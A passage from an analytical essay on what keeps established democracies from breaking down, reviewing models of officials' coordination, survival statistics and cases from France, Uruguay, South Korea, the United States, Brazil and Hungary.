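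A large enough reward makes a takeover possible but not certain, because officials must still expect enough others to join. With a powerless public, a reward of 3 and a leader who needs ten officials, an official should join only if he sees at least a 57 per cent chance that enough others will. A constitution can therefore hold for years simply because no official believes his colleagues are about to abandon it, and then fail quickly once officials start to expect that.

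Officials also have to trust the leader to reward them. Once he has destroyed the constitution, they can punish him for breaking his promise only by coordinating again, this time against a dictator. If five of the ten would have to turn on him, and each again had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by his own subordinates, the reward they require when the public is powerless rises from 1.9 to about 3.3. The risk of a broken promise deters only officials who foresee it. Apolte cites the German army commanders who let Hitler destroy the Weimar Republic because they expected to remove him afterwards. Hitler divided the security forces among competing organisations and made the commanders swear loyalty to him personally, and every later coup attempt failed.

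Everyone in the model weighs what they could gain and lose, but norms still matter because they affect whether subordinates obey unlawful orders. If more subordinates object and reliability falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the reward that ten officials require when the public is powerless rises from 1.9 to 5.2. Honest courts also help because they make it harder to keep a post after a failed attempt, while corruption makes it easier. Apolte therefore treats low corruption and a strong separation of powers as conditions for a democracy to enforce itself.

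A leader can weaken this defence by choosing who the officials are. If he fills 17 of the 20 posts with unconditional loyalists, he need only persuade the other three. With a powerless public, the reward he must offer them falls from 4.6 to 1.2. He may be able to make all 17 appointments lawfully. Apolte recommends independent rules for appointing judges and heads of agencies, and a division of power between levels of government. If the public were powerless, though, only other officials could stop a leader who ignored those rules.

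In practice, officials and the public often depend on each other. Apolte assumes that mass protest succeeds only if enough officials side with the protesters. A judge may also find it easier to rule against the government if she expects a public outcry if ministers ignored her ruling. The model assumes officials stay equally reliable when the public loses its power, so it may overstate how well officials would resist alone.

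### How strongly do citizens support democracy?

Judges and soldiers grow up in the same society as everyone else, so public attitudes may affect how they behave as well as how people vote. In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, Acemoglu and four co-authors used surveys from more than 110 countries to compare people in the same country who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, because of their age or the year of the survey. Those who had lived under it longer supported it more. Almost all of this effect came from years in which democracy had performed well, for example by delivering economic growth, peace and public services.

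This supports Rustow's idea of habituation but adds a condition. People seem to become attached to a democracy when it works for them, and voting alone does little to build that attachment. If governments that no longer feared their citizens also served them less well, each new generation would have less reason to support the system. A democracy could then survive for some time on the loyalty it had already earned.

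It is less clear that public support keeps democracies alive. In *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, Christopher Claassen combined many surveys into yearly estimates of support for democracy in 135 countries over up to 29 years. He found that higher support predicted later improvements in democracy, and that support was more firmly linked to the survival of existing democracies than to the emergence of new ones. But he analysed his estimates of support as if they were exact. When Yuehong Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt accounted for the uncertainty in the estimates, in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, the evidence for his conclusion disappeared, and adding more surveys did not restore it.

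The surveys are too imprecise to settle the matter, so support may still be important. Even a firm link between support and democratic survival would be compatible with both views of why democracies last, since citizens' values can also restrain rulers through the threat of revolt.

Survey answers may also overstate what people would give up for democracy. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked a national sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. They varied the candidates' parties and policies at random, and gave some of them an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported their opponents. Candidates who took such a position lost about 12 per cent of the vote on average. When parties and policies were combined as they are in real elections,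 the loss was only 3.5 per cent. Voters with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views were less likely than moderates to punish an undemocratic candidate.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. The Republican candidate won despite assaulting a journalist the day before the election, after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with those cast on election day and found that voters punished him mainly in politically moderate precincts.

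### Does punishment at the ballot box need revolt behind it?

A few principled voters can decide a close race. If 3.5 in every 100 voters switched to the opponent, a candidate heading for a win of 52 to 48 would lose by 48.5 to 51.5, but one heading for a win of 60 to 40 would still win easily. Voters who care about the rules therefore protect them better where parties are evenly matched than where one party dominates.

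Voting also works against breaches that are unlikely to provoke a revolt. Few people would risk arrest over a packed electoral commission, but they can vote against the government for it with little risk or effort. As long as the government would accept defeat, voting is an alternative to revolt. Voters may also remove a would-be autocrat before he controls the courts and the army.

If a government is prepared to ignore an election result, voters can't punish it at the ballot box unless someone enforces the result. Citizens might do this by threatening to revolt, if they met Fearon's conditions, or officials might do it by taking their orders from the winner. Electoral punishment therefore depends on someone being able to use force or refuse to obey the government, but it doesn't have to be a public able to revolt.

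The American experiment also gives some reason to doubt that citizens would provide this reserve. Someone who won't change their vote to defend the rules seems unlikely to face tear gas for them. But most of the offences in the experiment were limited, and voters had to weigh them against everything else on offer, including policies that might affect their own lives. A cancelled election is a much larger and more visible breach, so people who forgive limited offences may still resist it. The experiment measures how much erosion voters tolerate, and we can't infer from it how many would protest if elections ended.

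Little punishment for breaches might still weaken the threat of revolt by changing what people expect others to do. Ingham argues that citizens who are willing to defend democracy may stay home if they think polarisation has left too few others willing to join them.

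## What does the survival record of democracies show?

Enough democracies have broken down since 1789 for researchers to compare those that fell with those that lasted. The best-known finding is from 1997, when Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy in their data had fallen once its income per person exceeded Argentina's 1975 level of about $6,000.

Ansell and Samuels later did a similar count over about 3,200 democracy-years (one democracy for one year). Among democracies with less than $1,000 per person, 7 per cent became autocracies the following year. The rate was 3 per cent between $2,000 and $3,000, and 1 per cent or less between $5,000 and $9,000. There were no breakdowns in the 766 democracy-years above $9,000.

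### Richer democracies have fallen since

Later breakdowns have raised the highest income at which a democracy is known to have failed. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used several datasets that measure democracy differently. Polity measures political competition and limits on the executive, V-Dem combines ratings of many elements of democracy, the Lexical Index records whether countries hold competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote, and Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties. For each dataset, Treisman identified the richest democracy to break down and estimated the current risk of breakdown in the United States. He left out democracies that ended through foreign occupation.

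| Dataset | Richest democracy to break down | Longest-lived democracy to break down | Estimated yearly risk for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years | 0.04% |
| V-Dem | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years | 0.07% |
| Lexical Index | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years | 0.00002% |
| Freedom House ("free" countries) | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | Ratings begin only in 1972 | 0.6% |

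These incomes are in more recent prices than Przeworski and Limongi's, so the ceiling has risen less than it seems. The Argentine army overthrew the government in 1976, but no coup removed the government in Malaysia, Hungary or Turkey. In these newer cases, elected leaders undermined democracy at incomes that had seemed high enough to protect it from the army.

Treisman's risk estimates come from a survival model, which calculates the chance that a democracy breaks down in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model accounts for income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and several other factors. On most of the measures, a democracy with twice the income of another had a risk between a fifth and a third lower, other things equal. This effect is smaller than one would expect if democracies became safe above a certain income. In the version based on Polity, raising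 income from $10,000 to the American level of $55,000 would still leave about 35 per cent of the original risk. The rest of the American advantage comes from other factors, including the country's long history of democracy.

Together these advantages make the estimated American risk very low. On the Polity measure, Germany's estimated risk of ceasing to be a democracy in 1932 was 115 times that of the United States in 2018, and Chile's in 1972 was 234 times as high. Of the democracies that fell, Greece in 1949 had the lowest estimated risk, at 0.21 per cent a year.

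The choice of dataset makes a great difference, however. A democracy with a constant yearly risk of breakdown of 0.04 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of breaking down within a century, compared with about 45 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.6 per cent. Polity classed the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects this as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria, but if the classification was right, American democracy broke down at more than twice the income of any other democracy that has done so.

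Treisman also tested how well such models predict breakdowns. Using only data up to 1999 on income and state capacity (a government's ability to administer the country), he predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 on the Polity measure, exactly the number that occurred. On V-Dem's measure he predicted 19, but 40 occurred. Adding growth and signs of democratic fragility raised the V-Dem prediction to 46.

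Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, still considered an American breakdown extremely unlikely. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, an essay from April 2026, argues that older theories and deeper historical analysis would have revealed the risk of backsliding in Western democracies, above all the American one. The two views differ partly because the first concerns breakdown and the second backsliding. According to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary by Stanford's Europe Center of a talk by Treisman, he thinks erosion in the quality of American democracy is quite plausible even though breakdown is not. A low risk of breakdown is therefore little evidence that the quality of democracy will hold.

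### Does a democracy become safer with age?

*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counted 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Soldiers or other security forces carried out 55, and elected leaders 27. Six took place during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik examines whether democracies reach an age at which these dangers recede. He treats consolidation as a hidden condition that can be inferred from a large and lasting fall in the risk of breakdown. He uses a change-point model to estimate the age at which such a fall occurs and to test whether a sudden change fits the data better than a constant risk.

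Suppose researchers have records of 1,000 democracy-years below the age of 20 and 1,000 above it, with 30 breakdowns in the first group and 5 in the second. If age made no difference, each breakdown would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of finding 5 or fewer among the older democracies would be about 1 in 90,000. Age 20 would then be a good candidate for the change point. A change-point model makes this kind of comparison without fixing the age in advance.

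Svolik found that a democracy's risk of a coup drops sharply after about two decades. He estimates that this drop cuts the annual risk of breakdown from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, which raises the chance of surviving for 20 years from 54 to 90 per cent. He found no such drop in the risk of an incumbent takeover.

Some of the fall in risk could come from fragile democracies failing sooner, without any individual democracy becoming safer. If half of all new democracies were fragile, with a yearly risk of 6 per cent, and half were sturdy, with a risk of 0.5 per cent, the average risk would start at 3.25 per cent. As the fragile ones failed, the average among the survivors would fall to 1.8 per cent after 20 years and 1 per cent after 40. Svolik had tried to account for this in an earlier article, *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, by distinguishing democracies that survive because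 they are consolidated from those that survive for other reasons. But the data may not support such fine distinctions. When Ansell and Samuels added measures of inequality to Svolik's model, it often failed to produce usable estimates.

The risk of coups falls as democracies age, which fits almost every theory of why democracies last. Governments may have reformed armies left over from the old regime, as Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni suggest. Officers may have become used to obeying civilians. Citizens may have built parties and unions that could resist a coup, and plotters may have been deterred by them. The decline in risk alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

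The steady risk of takeovers is harder to explain by habit. If Rustow was right that convinced democrats gradually replace reluctant ones, presidents and prime ministers should become less dangerous along with generals. The steady risk also fits poorly with a simple version of the threat view, since citizens of an older democracy have had longer to develop a shared expectation that they would defend it. It fits Fearon's version better, because leaders who avoid open breaches can still take over by small steps, so the number of takeovers might not fall.

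The finding is uncertain. Svolik's data included only 27 takeovers, so he could have missed a modest decline in takeover risk as democracies age. Treisman, who also analysed coups and takeovers separately, found that longer experience of democracy went with a lower risk of takeover in both the Polity and Freedom House data. In the Lexical Index data, the estimated effects on coups and takeovers were both too uncertain to count as evidence. A cautious reading is that age clearly helps protect democracies against coups and may help against takeovers too.

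### Does inequality endanger democracies?

Acemoglu and Robinson's coup model predicts that unequal democracies should fall more often, but the evidence is mixed. Ansell and Samuels cite several studies that found more breakdowns in unequal democracies, and two that found no overall relationship. Treisman found none either. The more unequal democracies in his data were slightly safer, but the difference was never statistically significant. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* still names high and rising economic inequality as one of four threats that can lead to backsliding, along with polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, and leaders who expand their own power. Inequality could contribute to backsliding even if it seldom leads to outright breakdown.

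Ansell and Samuels think the kind of inequality matters. They measured land inequality by how little of the land consisted of family farms, adjusted for the share of people living outside cities. In data from 1955 to 2004, a democracy with land inequality in the middle of the range had a yearly risk of breakdown about 3.7 percentage points higher than one near the bottom. In data from 1820 to 1992, the difference was about 1 point. Income inequality had no clear effect in either period.

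They then split democracies at the median level of land inequality and recalculated each group's breakdown rate at each income level.

| Income per person | Breakdown rate where land was less unequal | Breakdown rate where land was more unequal |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000–4,000 | 3% of 67 democracy-years | 1% of 382 |
| $4,000–5,000 | 3% of 117 | 1% of 235 |
| $5,000–6,000 | 0% of 143 | 3% of 108 |
| $6,000–7,000 | 0% of 124 | 5% of 20 |
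| $7,000–8,000 | 0% of 97 | 0% of 23 |
| $8,000–9,000 | 0% of 91 | 4% of 24 |
| Over $9,000 | 0% of 694 | 0% of 72 |

No democracy broke down at incomes above $5,000 where land ownership was less unequal, or above $9,000 where it was more unequal. Ansell and Samuels conclude that part of the protection usually credited to wealth comes from the weakness of landowners in rich countries. The $9,000 limit depends on very few cases, though. The breakdown rates of 5 per cent between $6,000 and $7,000 and 4 per cent between $8,000 and $9,000 each reflect a single breakdown. Between $3,000 and $5,000, democracies with less unequal land ownership broke down more often.

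Ansell and Samuels interpret land inequality as a measure of how strong the landed elite is, but it may also measure how weak other people are. A labourer who depends on one landlord for work and housing can't easily strike or march against a coup that the landlord supports, while an independent farmer can. The link between land inequality and democratic breakdown is therefore consistent with a contest among elites, but also with the view that democracy depends on citizens who can resist.

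The weak results for income inequality count against the idea that rich elites in general overthrow democracies to avoid taxes. They are compatible with another part of Acemoglu and Robinson's work, the theory of captured democracy, in which the rich can get their way without a coup. Ansell and Samuels similarly argue that economic elites have disproportionate influence over policy even when everyone can vote.

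### Can protest bring a democracy down?

In the threat view, citizens defend democracy, but they may also turn against an elected government. *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2017) argues that voters lose faith in elections when bad leaders keep winning them. Their protests may remove a leader directly or give soldiers a chance to do so. The Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 amid widespread protests, and the Thai army seized power in 2014 after anti-government protests.

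In the model, each voter judges the government by personal experience and published economic information. Suppose the published figures show strong growth and everyone expects the government to win 60 per cent of the vote, but it wins only 52. Voters can infer that many other people have had a worse year than the figures implied, and that they have just re-elected a bad government. They take to the streets because the election failed to remove it. More accurate figures make this less likely because they help voters remove bad governments at the election.

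Hollyer and colleagues tested the theory on 88 spells of democracy, 19 of which collapsed. They measured transparency by how consistently governments reported 240 statistics, mostly economic, to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. When economic growth was average, the risk of collapse was 45 to 85 per cent lower in democracies that were one standard deviation more transparent, which is a typical difference between countries. Elected leaders in more transparent countries were also less likely to lose office by unconstitutional means.

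This effect is large, but it is estimated from 19 collapses, and the analysis includes no measure of protest. Governments that publish good statistics may also have capable civil services and well-run courts, which could themselves protect democracy. Hollyer and colleagues control for income to reduce this problem. Once they include transparency, the separate effect of income is hard to estimate, which they take as a sign that transparency may partly explain why rich democracies last.

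Even if Hollyer and colleagues' explanation is right, it doesn't settle what would happen if citizens could no longer revolt. In their formal model, democracy would be safer, because the only revolts are against elected leaders. But they also argue that dissatisfied citizens are unlikely to defend democracy when someone else attacks it. If so, transparency may work partly by keeping the public willing to resist a coup. Citizens who couldn't revolt would then pose no threat to democracy, but they also couldn't protect it from a coup.

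### Estimating a threat that nobody carries out

A count of revolts misses those that rulers prevented by giving way. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, try to measure the influence of revolts and coups that never happened. They first use factors such as the economy, the leader's health and experience, and the country's institutions to estimate each leader's risk of facing a revolution or a coup. They then test whether those risks predict later changes in the institutions.

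Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory centres on the "winning coalition", the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A leader who fears the masses should enlarge the coalition and become more accountable, while one who fears insiders should purge it and become more autocratic. When both dangers are high, the leader has to guess which is worse, and the direction of change becomes hard to predict. They find support for these predictions, and also find that the estimated risks of revolts and coups predict institutional change at least as well as actual revolts and coups do.

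This is useful evidence that leaders respond to threats before anyone carries them out. It also shows that the same government may fear both mass revolt and its own inner circle. But the theory explains how democracy could last without fear of revolt. When the winning coalition is large, its members get much of what they want through public goods such as roads and schools, and may have little to gain by making it smaller. Medium-sized coalitions are unstable because their members can do better if the coalition either grows or shrinks.

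The measure also estimates how likely people are to revolt given how the country is governed now, but the relevant risk in an established democracy is how likely they would be to revolt if the government broke the rules. Researchers could estimate the current chance of revolt in Denmark or Canada very accurately and still not know what would happen there after a cancelled election.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

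Income is among the most consistent predictors of democratic survival, yet each side can explain it. Przeworski thinks people in rich countries have too much to lose from a fight over power. Treisman cites other scholars who argue that development makes citizens harder to control, because when they are educated and well connected to each other they can watch their rulers and resist attempts to seize power. Wealth may also lead people to value democracy for its own sake. It pays for unions, newspapers and associations as well as for courts and civil servants.

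To separate these explanations, researchers would need democracies in which the causes don't occur together, such as rich countries with helpless citizens and poor ones with powerful citizens, but there are few of either. Treisman's measure of state capacity is so closely correlated with income (0.86) that he could barely distinguish their effects. When he added state capacity, inequality and oil revenue to his models, income no longer had a statistically significant effect on any of the five measures he used. But the fuller models also covered fewer countries and years, so this doesn't show that income is unimportant. Acemoglu and Robinson have argued that the link between income and changes of regime is spurious, which would mean that something else made some countries both rich and democratic.

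Direct evidence that democratic values protect democracy is no stronger. Treisman reanalysed Claassen's data on public support for democracy and found that higher support predicted better democracy only in weaker, "electoral" democracies. In liberal democracies, the group closest to established ones, the effect was almost exactly zero. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support tended to rise as the quality of democracy fell. People may value democracy more when they see it in danger, so these figures don't prove that values have no effect. But they give little support to the idea that democracies decline because citizens stop believing in them.

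He also re-examined a study of political leaders' attitudes in 20 Latin American countries between 1945 and 2005, in which democracies broke down more often when powerful groups opposed democracy. The relationship disappeared when he excluded Argentina and Uruguay. In four of the five breakdowns in those two countries, the army that carried out the coup was one of the groups that favoured dictatorship. These cases show that generals who oppose democracy endanger it, but a general theory of norms needs much broader evidence.

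Measuring popular organisation directly would help, but it would not remove the difficulty. If democracies with strong unions and associations last longer, the reason may be that plotters fear these groups. But the groups may also thrive because democracy is secure, or protect it by getting out the vote for parties that can win elections. Researchers can reduce the problem of reverse causation by measuring organisation well before any breakdown. Separating the groups' electoral role from their power to deter plotters is harder, because the same members who could strike against a coup also canvass at election time.

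Breakdowns among rich, old democracies are also too rare for their survival to tell us much. Suppose 20 established democracies each faced a 0.04 per cent risk of breakdown a year, which is Treisman's Polity estimate, and their citizens then lost the ability to revolt. The chance that all 20 survived the next 25 years would be about 82 per cent if this loss made no difference to the risk, and still about 55 per cent if it tripled the risk. Twenty-five years without a breakdown would therefore be only weak evidence that the threat of revolt had never mattered.

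## Who stopped the attempts to overturn established democracies?

When someone tries to overturn an old democracy, we can see how citizens, judges and soldiers act, who stops the attempt and how much the public contributes. But we can't learn from these cases how many plotters gave up the idea beforehand. Those who go ahead either don't fear a revolt or think they can defeat one, so the threat of revolt has already failed to deter them.

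### When soldiers take sides

On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired French generals used a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers to seize Algiers. They wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. Three quarters of French voters had backed Algerian self-determination in a referendum that January.

Other soldiers were the first to obstruct the generals. The army commander in Oran, Algeria's second city, refused to join them, and air force pilots flew transport planes back to France, leaving the plotters fewer planes for an attack on Paris. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria, most of them conscripts, and many heard him on transistor radios in their barracks. Soldiers in unit after unit stopped following the plotters' orders.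 That night the prime minister, Michel Debré, asked citizens to go to the airfields if paratroopers landed and talk them out of the revolt. About ten million workers went on strike for an hour the next day, and by 26 April the revolt was over.

The generals would probably have failed without the strike, which did them no direct harm in Algiers and began when they were already losing control of the army. But the soldiers who refused to follow them were mostly civilians doing national service, unlike the professional paratroopers who took Algiers for the plotters. These conscripts came from France, which had just voted for Algerian self-determination, and many of them wanted to go home.

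Three years earlier, the army in Algeria had got much of what it wanted. In May 1958 its officers backed an uprising by French settlers, sent paratroopers to Corsica and prepared to land in Paris. Some 200,000 people marched through Paris to defend the republic, but the government couldn't rely on its troops, and on 1 June parliament voted de Gaulle, the officers' choice, into power. He kept elections going under a new constitution. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) gives this change of republic as an example of a crisis that was not "autocratization", its term for a substantial and lasting decline in democracy. French citizens came out to defend the government in both years, but it survived only in 1961, when most of the army obeyed it.

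Uruguay's unions went much further than an hour's strike. By 1973 the country had gone 31 years without a coup, and the unions had resolved in 1964 to answer any new one with a general strike. In February 1973 the army and air force rejected President Juan María Bordaberry's new defence minister. The navy sided with the president at first and sealed off the old centre of Montevideo. Bordaberry called on citizens to support him, but few came. He was unpopular, and some on the left hoped the rebellious officers would carry out their promised social reforms. Bordaberry gave way and let the armed forces share in government. When he dissolved parliament on 27 June, the armed forces were united behind him.

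The unions kept their word, and workers began to occupy factories the same day. The government banned the union federation, sent troops to clear the factories and allowed employers to dismiss strikers. Some workers reoccupied their factories after the soldiers left. Police and soldiers broke up a large demonstration in Montevideo on 9 July, and two days later the federation called off the strike. The military remained in control until 1985.

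Uruguay is strong evidence that the capacity to revolt isn't enough. The unions made their threat publicly and carried it out for 15 days, but failed to deter or reverse the coup. A defender of the threat view could reply that citizens missed their chance in February, when the navy and the army were on opposite sides and a large crowd might have strengthened the president's resolve. If so, the public's power depended on a split it had not created. Uruguayans later did more damage to the regime by voting. In a 1980 referendum, 57 per cent of voters rejected the military's proposed constitution, and the generals accepted the result.

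South Korea had been a democracy for almost four decades when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled parliament, of paralysing the state. A military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's. But under the constitution the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demands it, so parliament could end it if enough members managed to meet and vote.

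After Yoon declared martial law, legislators climbed the fence around parliament to get past the police. Their staff blocked the doors with furniture, and thousands of people gathered outside, some of them standing in front of military vehicles. The army was slow to act. An officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, and a colonel later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to parliament. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building but did not force their way into the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

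The legislators ended martial law, but the crowd and the soldiers gave them the time they needed to do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed parliament's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. The public more plausibly changed the result here than in any of the other attempts, but a few thousand unarmed people could not have held off troops determined to clear the building.

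The public probably mattered in the following days too. The first vote to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December when most of his party boycotted it. After a week of mass protests, at least 12 members of his party voted with the opposition and parliament impeached him. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

### When a president asks officials to change the result

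After Donald Trump lost the American presidential election of November 2020, he spent two months trying to overturn the result, which he needed to do in at least three states. Judges, including some he had appointed, rejected dozens of lawsuits. A Republican on Michigan's election board voted to certify the state's count. On 2 January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, also a Republican, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than his margin of defeat, and the official refused. Justice Department leaders threatened to resign when Trump considered replacing the department's head with someone who would support his claims. Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes when Congress met to count them on 6 January.

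A crowd also took part, but on Trump's side. His supporters broke into the Capitol and delayed the count by several hours.

The attempt would probably have failed without any action by the public after election day. Activist groups had planned hundreds of protests in case Trump interfered with the count, but called most of them off when the counting continued. Officials may have considered the possibility of such protests, but the pressure they could see came mostly from people who wanted them to give in. Because enough officials refused, nobody found out what other citizens would have done if the officials had given in.

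In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the election of October 2022. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that he had discussed plans with them to overturn the result, and that they had refused. On 8 January 2023, a week after his successor Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped the army would intervene, but it didn't. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

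Stopping an attempt doesn't necessarily repair the damage. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that many Brazilians still believe Bolsonaro's false claims of a rigged election, and that efforts to charge senior officers have worsened relations between the army and the civilian government. Kaufman writes in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* that the country's institutions did not return to their earlier balance after Trump's defeat. Trump won the 2024 election, and on his first day back in office he pardoned most of the people convicted over the attack on the Capitol.

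Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, describes what followed as a campaign to expand presidential power and suppress dissent. Courts, state governments and millions of demonstrators opposed it. In November 2025 Cebul thought the protesters' biggest problem was building a broad electoral coalition with an unpopular Democratic Party, and he considered repression limited. He argues that the protesters must eventually win political power to succeed, so the protests matter mainly for what they contribute to elections and other institutions.

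### Sixteen years of small steps in Hungary

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. It wrote a new constitution and electoral law. Libertatea's *Președintele Ungariei și-a semnat propria „demisie” prin modificarea Constituției* describes how the party also placed loyalists in supposedly independent institutions, including the Constitutional Court and the presidency. András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court, says the system was designed to survive even if Fidesz lost an election.

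Hungarians protested many times. In 2014 crowds in Budapest made the government drop a proposed tax on internet use within days. But protests against the new constitution, and later against a law aimed at a leading university, stopped neither. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl 2025) may help explain the difference. It finds that widespread attacks on civil liberties are the most likely to bring people onto the streets. But in the worst cases of erosion, a party captures the legislature and then gradually takes control of the courts. After that, every kind of resistance becomes much less effective, even at elections, because the government can legally disqualify its main opponents and tilt the rules. This is close to Fearon's worry that citizens never get a clear signal to rebel when democracy is eroded in small steps.

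Yet Hungary's voters did remove Orbán. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026), and parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. As the largest party, Tisza received extra seats under the electoral system Fidesz had designed.

The public brought about this change by voting, not by revolt. It is harder to say why Orbán's government then gave up power. It may have expected an uprising if it stayed, but it also had no plausible way to dispute such a large defeat, it depended on membership of the European Union, and its officials had little to gain from standing by it. Almost every theory of democratic survival predicts that a leader will leave office after losing so badly.

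Magyar then used his own two-thirds majority to remove officials Fidesz had left in office. In July 2026 parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote (Lidovky.cz, *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*). The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok on the ground that society had lost trust in him. His role was mostly ceremonial, but he could send new laws to the Constitutional Court for review. Judges on that court must now retire at 70, which forces out four of the 15, including the court's president. The court also regained the power to review laws on the budget. A limit of 12 years in parliament will keep several leading Fidesz politicians from standing again.

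Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). In a statement covered in Večernji list's *Mađarski predsjednik potpisao zakon koji završava njegov mandat*, he said he had to sign because the change was lawful, but that it damaged the rule of law and set a bad precedent. Orbán called it tyranny and urged people to protest. He had also said that Hungary would have a right to resist if anyone removed the president by force. Baka supported the removal.

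Judges loyal to an autocrat may hold the same offices, with the same guarantees, as independent judges in a democracy, so people who agree that citizens should defend the constitution can disagree about which side is attacking it. But acting more cautiously also has drawbacks. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the Polish government elected in 2023 tried to reform the courts and public media while President Andrzej Duda and the Constitutional Tribunal, both allied with the previous ruling party, obstructed it.

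### How often do democracies recover?

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) examined how often democracies survive once they start to decline, as Hungary's did. They studied 96 declines in 64 countries between 1900 and 2019, using V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. A decline starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and they counted it if the total fall reached at least 0.10. In any given year, about 2 per cent of democracies began such a decline.

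Twelve of the episodes were still under way at the end of the period. Of the other 84, only 19 (23 per cent) ended without a breakdown of democracy. Other writers often cite this result. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper on automation and the decline of democracy, von Knebel (2026) writes that only a fifth of democracies avoid "an ultimate breakdown". The evidence doesn't support the word "ultimate", because Boese and colleagues stopped following each country once its democracy had broken down.

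Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute followed countries for longer and found that many recovered. Of the 204 finished declines they counted between 1900 and 2022, 98, or 48 per cent, led to a "democratic turnaround", meaning that the democracy score began a substantial rise within five years of the decline's end. Since the mid-1990s the share has been about 70 per cent. In a later count that runs to 2023, Nord puts the overall share at 52 per cent.

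Suppose a democracy's score falls from 0.75 to 0.40. It becomes an autocracy, holds one unfair election and recovers to 0.74 four years later. Boese and colleagues would count this as a failure because democracy broke down, while Nord and colleagues would count it as a turnaround. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 included a period of autocracy. Now suppose an autocracy's score falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and returns to 0.34. Boese and colleagues would leave it out because it was never a democracy, but Nord and colleagues would count it as a turnaround too.

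| Where the count starts | What counts as success | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies in decline, 1900–2019 | The country remains a democracy throughout | 19 of 84 (23%) |
| All countries in decline, 1900–2022 | The score starts to rise substantially within five years | 98 of 204 (48%) |
| All countries in decline, mid-1990s to 2022 | The same | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| Democracies that broke down, 1994–2023 | Democracy returns in a turnaround | 54% |

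The last row comes from a policy brief that V-Dem published in January 2025. According to the brief, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome. More than half of the democracies that broke down in that period have since been restored.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that "come back" is too generous. They note that about half of all the turnarounds that restored a country's earlier score began and ended outside democracy. Of the countries that did return to democracy before 1994, more than four fifths kept their restored level for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The test is strict, because a country can fail it by slipping back a little while remaining a democracy. But if a threat of revolt restored democracy for only three years at a time, it would offer little protection.

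These averages may be misleading for old democracies. Boese and colleagues found that countries with more experience of democracy were both less likely to start declining and more likely to survive a decline, so an old democracy's chance of survival may be better than one in five. The data may also miss attempts that fail quickly, since a coup that collapses in four days might not lower a country's score by 0.10. Some turnarounds are not evidence about the role of citizens or courts at home. Nord and colleagues' count includes European countries that Nazi Germany or its allies occupied, which became democracies again after liberation.

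Recoveries seem more likely to succeed when they begin early. The V-Dem brief reports that successful recoveries usually began within four to six years of the start of the decline, about one electoral cycle. It found no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that had broken down and then regained its earlier level after more than a decade of decline. V-Dem dates Hungary's breakdown to 2018, and Orbán's party governed for 16 years, so Hungary would be a rare exception if it regained its earlier level of democracy.

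### Comparing courts, elections and protest

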